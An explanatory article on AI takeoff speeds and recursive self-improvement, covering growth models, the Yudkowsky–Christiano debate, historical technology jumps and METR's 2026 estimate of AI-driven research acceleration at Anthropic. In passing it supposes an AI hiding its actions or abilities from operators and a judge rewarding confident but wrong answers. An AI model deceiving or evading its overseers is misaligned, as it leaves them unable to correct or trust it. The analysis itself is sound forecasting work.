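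The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular inventions. They attributed a 2,700-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefits grow with a model's size, and only a 2.6-fold gain to changes that help equally at any size. If compute stopped growing, much of the gain that depends on size might stop too, and the efficiency return could then be far below 1.

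The model assumes compute is used only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments, so even if both conditions hold, the loop could still stall in the way Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. But the model also leaves out some advantages AI could have. It counts an AI with far better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as more efficient, and it can't represent what would happen once AI did everything.

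### Training time and results that are hard to check

Suppose a company spends three months designing a model and three months training it. If AI did the design work ten times as fast, the whole cycle would take 3.3 months instead of six, so it would be less than twice as fast. Even instant design would leave three months of training. This is partly why Ord emphasizes generation time so heavily.

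Better software can shorten training runs. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would let a company train the same model in nine days instead of ninety, or train a better model for the full ninety days, but not both. To avoid this trade-off, the company would have to find improvements that don't need a full training run, such as upgrades to an existing model or to the tools around it.

A fast loop also doesn't help if AI can't tell which changes are improvements. Suppose an automated judge favours answers that sound confident. The next model learns to sound confident, whether or not it is right, and may then help to judge its successor. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that unreliable feedback can steer improvement in the wrong direction and that errors can build up from one round to the next. When a model tries to correct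 its own answers without outside evidence, it sometimes makes them worse. They also point out that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

How far this slows AI research depends on how much of it AI can check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is optimistic, arguing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles mathematics. AI has surpassed the best humans within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, as in programming contests, and Patel thinks AI research also allows this kind of practice. Patel doesn't extend the argument to all office work, and concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

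AI can easily check whether a new training method lowers a small model's error rate. Checking that the method also works on the largest models may take a training run that uses a lot of compute, so the shortage of compute would again be a limit. It is also hard to score a model's judgement over months of work. Better tests would help with both problems, especially tests that use little compute to predict how a full-sized model will perform.

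### Thorstad's and Naam's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than humans rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

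Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that returns diminish but argue that the feedback from automated research could be strong enough to overcome this. Thorstad's chip example supports them. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times, which is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. A software loop with returns like that would accelerate sharply. But the estimates for AI software are much closer to one doubling for each doubling of effort, so the objection about diminishing returns is stronger for software than for chips.

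Thorstad also argues that a single slow part can hold up a whole process. Tadepalli's second ceiling is a mathematical version of this objection, and it prevents an explosion only if the human share of the work shrinks too slowly. Another objection is that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength. But those gains are steady on the standard chess rating, where each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so the odds have risen exponentially. This objection is hard to settle because general intelligence has no agreed scale.

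Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for strong evidence before anyone accepts such an unusual pattern of growth. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions of an explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt that one has a substantial probability.

The futurist Ramez Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) tentatively puts the current feedback loop at a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Tadepalli's central estimate, published a month later, is just above that threshold. Naam's calculation draws on a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which relies on measuring how research responds to AI overall. Tadepalli infers that response from historical trends, which takes more assumptions but uses more data.

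Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), cites evidence from OpenAI that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. We would expect this if experiments depend mainly on compute, and it suggests that AI labour is a poor substitute for compute. These figures don't measure whether the experiments got better, which is how extra thought would help most.

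Naam also notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested, so AI may be further from automating research than its time horizon implies. But Tadepalli's capability return depends on how fast the time horizon grows, so it would fall only if AI were also improving more slowly on real research than on METR's tests.

Naam's September article also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that METR has since found an acceleration inside Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Much of the data is private, so outsiders can't easily check this.

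Naam doubts that huge numbers of agents would prevent a slowdown. Running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews it adds little on harder problems. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that as a company uses more agents and compute, the agents duplicate more of each other's work and more effort is wasted. In the growth equation, this would mean a low $\lambda$. The best counterexample is OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours. It shows that a large group can solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't show how much a smaller group would have achieved with the same model.

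### Automating factories as well as research

If software alone can't sustain the loop, AI could still sustain it by increasing the supply of compute. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes one view, that a lasting explosion needs AI and robots to take over everything that goes into making AI, including the research, the chip factories, the machines inside them and the power supply.

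This would remove the limit in the table above, where research stalls because labour grows while compute stays fixed. If both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold at any value of $\sigma$, even if the two are perfect complements. But the speed of the loop would then depend on how quickly the physical work gets done.

George Hotz, a programmer who runs a hardware company, doubts that intelligence can do much about delays in making and shipping hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he points out that making a chip takes three months and a boat from China takes three weeks. Sometimes a supplier sends the wrong part, or a device fails after 20 minutes. Faster thinking won't speed up the boat, but it could reduce the number of wrong parts and failed designs, and automated factories could build more factories. The delays therefore limit how fast the loop runs without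 preventing growth.

Suppose automated industry took a year to build a second copy of itself, including all its mines, power stations and chip factories. The supply of chips could then grow about a thousandfold in ten years. That is much slower than a software explosion lasting months, but the economy would still double every year, as fast as the one-year doubling in Christiano's test.

Planned Obsolescence expects a slow takeoff, but one that still makes the world unrecognisable within years of AI automating science. People would see physical signs, such as robots taking over factory work, before AI could do all of a scientist's job. On the fast view, AI becomes far superhuman within months while the physical world hardly changes, and then develops centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days.

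## Where sudden jumps could come from, and why progress is uneven

AI could also leap ahead without a feedback loop. One new idea might bring the progress people expected to take ten years, or a system might acquire the last of several skills that are of little use until it has them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such jumps are likely. Paul Christiano thinks they become rare once many people are trying to improve a technology.

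### A missing idea, a missing skill and idle computers

Intelligence may be simpler than it looks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists reasons to suspect this, including that human intelligence evolved fairly quickly. If a simple method remains undiscovered, whoever finds it could gain years of progress at once. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares such a discovery to Newton's calculus, a single piece of abstract knowledge that made a huge range of problems easier to solve.

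AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Someone who expects a jump therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reduces the dispute to whether early gains in human-designed AGI would come mainly from existing systems improving along their current curves or from a new kind of system starting on a much steeper one.

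A jump could also come when AI gains the last skill it needs for a job. Suppose an AI agent can plan experiments and analyse data but can't notice its own mistakes. A laboratory has to check everything the agent does, so using it saves little time. If a modest improvement lets it catch its mistakes, it can suddenly work alone. This happens only if the skills are of little use separately, and usually they are of some use, because people can do the parts of a job that AI can't.

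Idle computers might make a jump bigger, but only if the new AI system is much better than its predecessor. Finding and training a good system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that succeeds will already own enough computers to run a great many copies, as in Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI. But a new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, and nobody notices a jump because those machines already had a slightly worse one. OpenAI's computers likewise already run slightly worse models.

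A new method might instead use compute that the old one couldn't. Suppose the best training method gains nothing from using more than 1,000 chips, and a company owns 100,000 that it uses for other things. A method without that limit could immediately use a hundred times as much compute. This kind of jump also depends on a new idea, because if existing methods could easily gain a lot from extra hardware, developers would probably be using it already.

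### Yudkowsky's and Christiano's premises

Christiano argues against jumps on the grounds that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky goes through this argument line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI would come before a powerful one, but thinks this establishes very little. The worse version might come only hours earlier, or it might be similar in design but not in ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

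He rejects the premise about its effects. A system with 95% of the right ideas need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, yet it played Go far better than expected from the trend. Nor does 95% of the ability always have 95% of the effect. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might misbehave. By contrast, an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up vaccination, because nearly all the delay comes after the design.

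Yudkowsky's best-known example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They share about 95% of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have no spaceships at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a brain can produce abilities ranging from chipping flint to building power stations, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

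Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up such improvements as they go. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language, which lets people share what they learn, rather than to being much cleverer as individuals.

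Yudkowsky concedes that aiming for general ability should change the shape of the curve, but he objects that this doesn't make it smooth, and that Christiano hasn't worked out how design improvements turn into ability. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky hasn't worked this out either. A single transition, produced by a process very unlike engineering, can show that a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely one is.

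His other main example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. With the 57th layer in place, the average reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have levelled off.

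The returns to research, $r$, also have a threshold at 1, but crossing it has a much milder effect. In the growth equation with $\lambda = 1$, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 0.7% longer than the last at $r = 0.99$, and about 0.7% less time at $r = 1.01$, so the two would be hard to tell apart for the first ten doublings. Enrico Fermi, who led the reactor project, had also calculated in advance that the reaction would sustain itself somewhere between layers 56 and 57, while AI developers have no such calculation.

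Christiano's case for gradual progress in Yudkowsky and Christiano is that the more people have explored a field, the more work it takes to do much better than the current best. He thinks this pattern holds strongly in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. On his account, AlphaGo could jump ahead because few people had put serious effort into Go programs. Yudkowsky's counterexample is Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But digital currency was a tiny field at the time, and Christiano would expect exceptions in such fields.

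AI is now one of the largest investments in the world, so by Christiano's argument, jumps should be rarer now than when AlphaGo appeared. He still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, to find out how often technologies jump. It measures each *discontinuity*, or leap above the earlier trend, by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If the next record is 800, the gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

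The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years as substantial and jumps of at least 100 years as large. They also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the earlier trend, since noise produces apparent jumps by chance. They found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large ones were clear breaks, and ten events produced all 14.

| Event | Record it broke | Years of earlier progress |
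|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
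| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. On average, a trend had such a jump about once per thousand years, which implies roughly a 1% chance in any given decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in these trends.

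Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* how gradual progress produced some of the jumps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of improvement in their speed appeared in the record for crossing the Atlantic all at once. An AI skill could similarly improve unnoticed until some other weakness stopped holding it back.

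Anyone who had tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming. Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because they depended on newly discovered physics. Conventional explosives had become about four times as powerful by weight over a thousand years, while the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums to build them. Yudkowsky has in mind a similarly late discovery about intelligence.

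The rest of the evidence mostly favours Christiano. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other measures. Several of the records were ones few people had reason to pursue. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The study found no jump of ten years or more in the two areas of AI it covered, chess and image recognition, though its image data went back only two years. AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting a large jump in AI, and called the question open.

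This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study measures jumps in years of earlier progress. Software for language models has recently become roughly three times as efficient each year. A hundredfold improvement overnight would therefore count as only about four years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity. Yet a company with such a method could run a hundred times as many AI researchers on the same computers.

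### How the measuring scale creates or hides a jump

Nuclear weapons made a jump in explosive power per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. The size of a jump also depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if all ships followed that pattern, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

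The same thing happens when a test gives credit only for complete success. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an AI must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. The table gives calculated results.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Average number of steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|
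| 80% | 1% | 5 |
| 85% | 4% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 12% | 10 |
| 95% | 36% | 20 |
| 99% | 82% | 100 |

Success on each step rises by four or five percentage points per row, but success on the whole task barely rises at first. More than half of its total gain comes in the last row. Someone who tested only whole tasks might see 1% success one year and 4% the next, and conclude that AI was hopeless at them.

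The last column illustrates Ord's point about such scales. If success on each step reached 100%, the number of steps per mistake would become infinite. An AI that never failed at these tasks would be useful, but it wouldn't be infinitely intelligent. Progress can also be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning, and people often disagree about which scale is more natural.

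Researchers argued over this effect in language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

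In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring had caused most of the apparent jumps in ability. A test that requires an exact answer gives a model no credit for getting four digits out of five right. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

This explains the sharp curves, but the sudden change still matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless even if the rest are right. The blogger Gwern made a related point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes. GPT-3 predicted text about as well as the earlier trend implied, but nobody could have worked out from its score which new things it would be able to do.

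Christiano replied that he would also predict gradual change in measures people care about, such as what customers pay for AI or how many jobs it does. Yudkowsky doubted that these measures would give warning, because regulation could keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities. A smooth trend helps people prepare only if they know where along it the important abilities appear. They can calculate this from the table for the 20-step task, but for most real work nobody knows how many steps there are or how the mistakes are related.

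### Why "human level" has no single date

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test, have risen very quickly. The test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

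FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The scores alone don't show whether these were jumps in ability or steady improvements that crossed the steep part of a curve like the one in the table. ARC-AGI-3 had no earlier trend to compare with, so AI Impacts' method doesn't apply to it. The benchmark's designers also chose tasks that AI couldn't yet do. The 30-point difference between the two setups shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

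Progress is slower where the work is longer or harder to check. At 99% success on each step, an AI completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Ord adds that performance may level off where AI can't practise on problems with checkable answers. Software development already shows the difference. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

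AI therefore reaches "human level" at a different time for each task, and even for one task the date depends on the setup and on how reliable the work must be. To replace a person in a whole job, an AI needs every skill the job involves. By the time self-driving cars handle every situation well enough to go without a driver, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety would then jump when the cars replaced human drivers, even though their ability to see bicycles had improved gradually for years.

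AI Impacts doubts that such replacements usually happen all at once. A car that can't yet drive itself can still warn its driver about a bicycle, so much of the safety gain comes early. The jump is larger when people can't divide the work with AI. Suppose AI passes the average worker at one part of a job in 2025, at another in 2028 and at the last in 2031. If an employer can hand over each part separately, the job changes over six years. If one worker, human or AI, has to do the whole job, nothing changes until AI takes over in 2031, when it has already been better than the average worker at one part for six years.

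## What measurements and forecasts show so far

Benchmark scores show what AI can do, but not whether AI is speeding up its own development. Judging that requires knowing how good a company's unreleased models are, when its staff started using them and how much compute went into training them. Outsiders rarely see any of this. The best evidence so far comes from METR's investigation of a single company, Anthropic, in the autumn of 2026.

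### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

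The main measurement uses a composite score. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine results from many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that for models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees gained access.

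After October 2025, index scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR also had evidence that it couldn't publish. Based on all its evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

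METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

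AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore mostly measuring people who work faster with AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next year.

### A steeper line or a rising curve

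Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the public evidence, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

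The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated the company's progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began that year, offered a rival explanation after METR's report appeared. Epoch's public index shows the industry's best scores rising about twice as fast from 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on a large scale. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's own speed-up came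 in late 2025 and looks much the same: the slope suddenly doubled and then stayed roughly constant. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

METR partly agrees, since it also says other factors played a large role in late 2025. The dispute is about why progress was still fast a year later. METR attributes this to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

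A better training method would make the line steeper once, after which it would stay straight, whereas feedback from AI that improves AI could make it keep getting steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a simpler explanation, in which its scores jumped once and then returned to the old pace, but that its unreleased models don't support it. Even so, a line that got steeper and stayed steeper fits both METR's explanation and nostalgebraist's.

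Whether the pace has fully doubled matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models improve. Anthropic crosses the policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its report was a speedup of just under 2 times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk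 from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published data don't show whether the speedup is above or below 2.

### Slower gains in judgement

AECI mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR tested a wider range of work in its next capability update, two weeks later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, add that this progress has become more difficult to track.

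In its update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its earlier tests, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depended on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

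Designing a good evaluation is similar to choosing what to research, which is the part of research Narayanan expects people to keep. METR's two findings are compatible. Anthropic's researchers can work faster because AI does the programming, while they still decide what to program.

The time horizon has also become harder to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 had hardly improved on its predecessor, and at the high end, its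 horizon was already almost three times Cotra's year-end forecast. METR had too few very long tasks to narrow the interval.

### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

AI companies and their staff have reported speed-ups from almost nothing to twelvefold. Most of the spread comes from measuring different things.

| Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them at their own work |
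| 8 times | Lines of code per engineer per day at Anthropic |
| 3 times | Median speed-up that people reported in a METR survey |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Median rise in the value of their work in the same survey |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index compared with its earlier growth |
| No significant speed-up | Google DeepMind's overall AI progress, by its own account |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

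Thomas Kwa tried to use the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, but others at METR dispute his assumptions. A simple case shows why the estimate is difficult. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, then eliminating coding time would let them finish at most twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that they are writing code they once wouldn't have bothered with, or that extra code can replace some of the other work.

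Speed also differs from value, because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. In the survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt answers this high. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey in the report had too few respondents and too few answer options to be much use, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

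Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 looks like the opposite of METR's finding. The company reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily, and attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But its index and Anthropic's use different scales, so we can't tell whether "steady" at Google is slower or faster than "doubled" at Anthropic. The two companies may also have started from different speeds.

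A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report could both be right. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace. Or the situation may have changed, since the company released several models between the two statements.

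### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Before measurements like METR's existed, forecasters had to model the effect of AI on research. Davidson's 2023 model centered on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including tasks in chip design and software research, and this makes effective compute grow faster.

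Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, closing that gap takes four years. If the first tenfold increase takes a year but automation makes each later one take a quarter less time than the one before, it takes about 2.7 years. Davidson's estimate of about three years relied on guesses about how wide the gap is and how much automation helps.

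Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning in reverse, inferring from METR's result how much help researchers must be getting from AI. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from training compute. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from growth in training compute. If that growth doesn't change, then to double overall progress, software must improve faster by a factor of

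$\frac{2-s}{1-s}$

This is 2.5 if $s$ is a third and 3 if $s$ is a half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figure.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that $\sigma$ is 1, so the pace of software research rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that pace therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. A year of faster progress has also used up easy ideas faster than usual, so the labour multiple needed today should be higher, perhaps about ten. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

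Ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's polls, but the polls are imprecise, and Cotra allows that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The second step also relies on an assumption about how well thought can replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, extra labour alone could not double the pace, and METR's result would have to come partly from something else, such as more compute for experiments. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that is some evidence that compute limits progress less than a $\sigma$ of 0.5 implies.

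Cotra then considers what happens if the speed-up compounds, with better AI making researchers faster still. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This is the least secure part of the argument, because it requires $r$ to be above 1 and estimates fall on both sides of that value. About half of Tadepalli's simulations ended in an intelligence explosion.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

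*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

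The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

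METR's report led the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to change their predictions. Before the report, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, if it could have only one or the other. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028.

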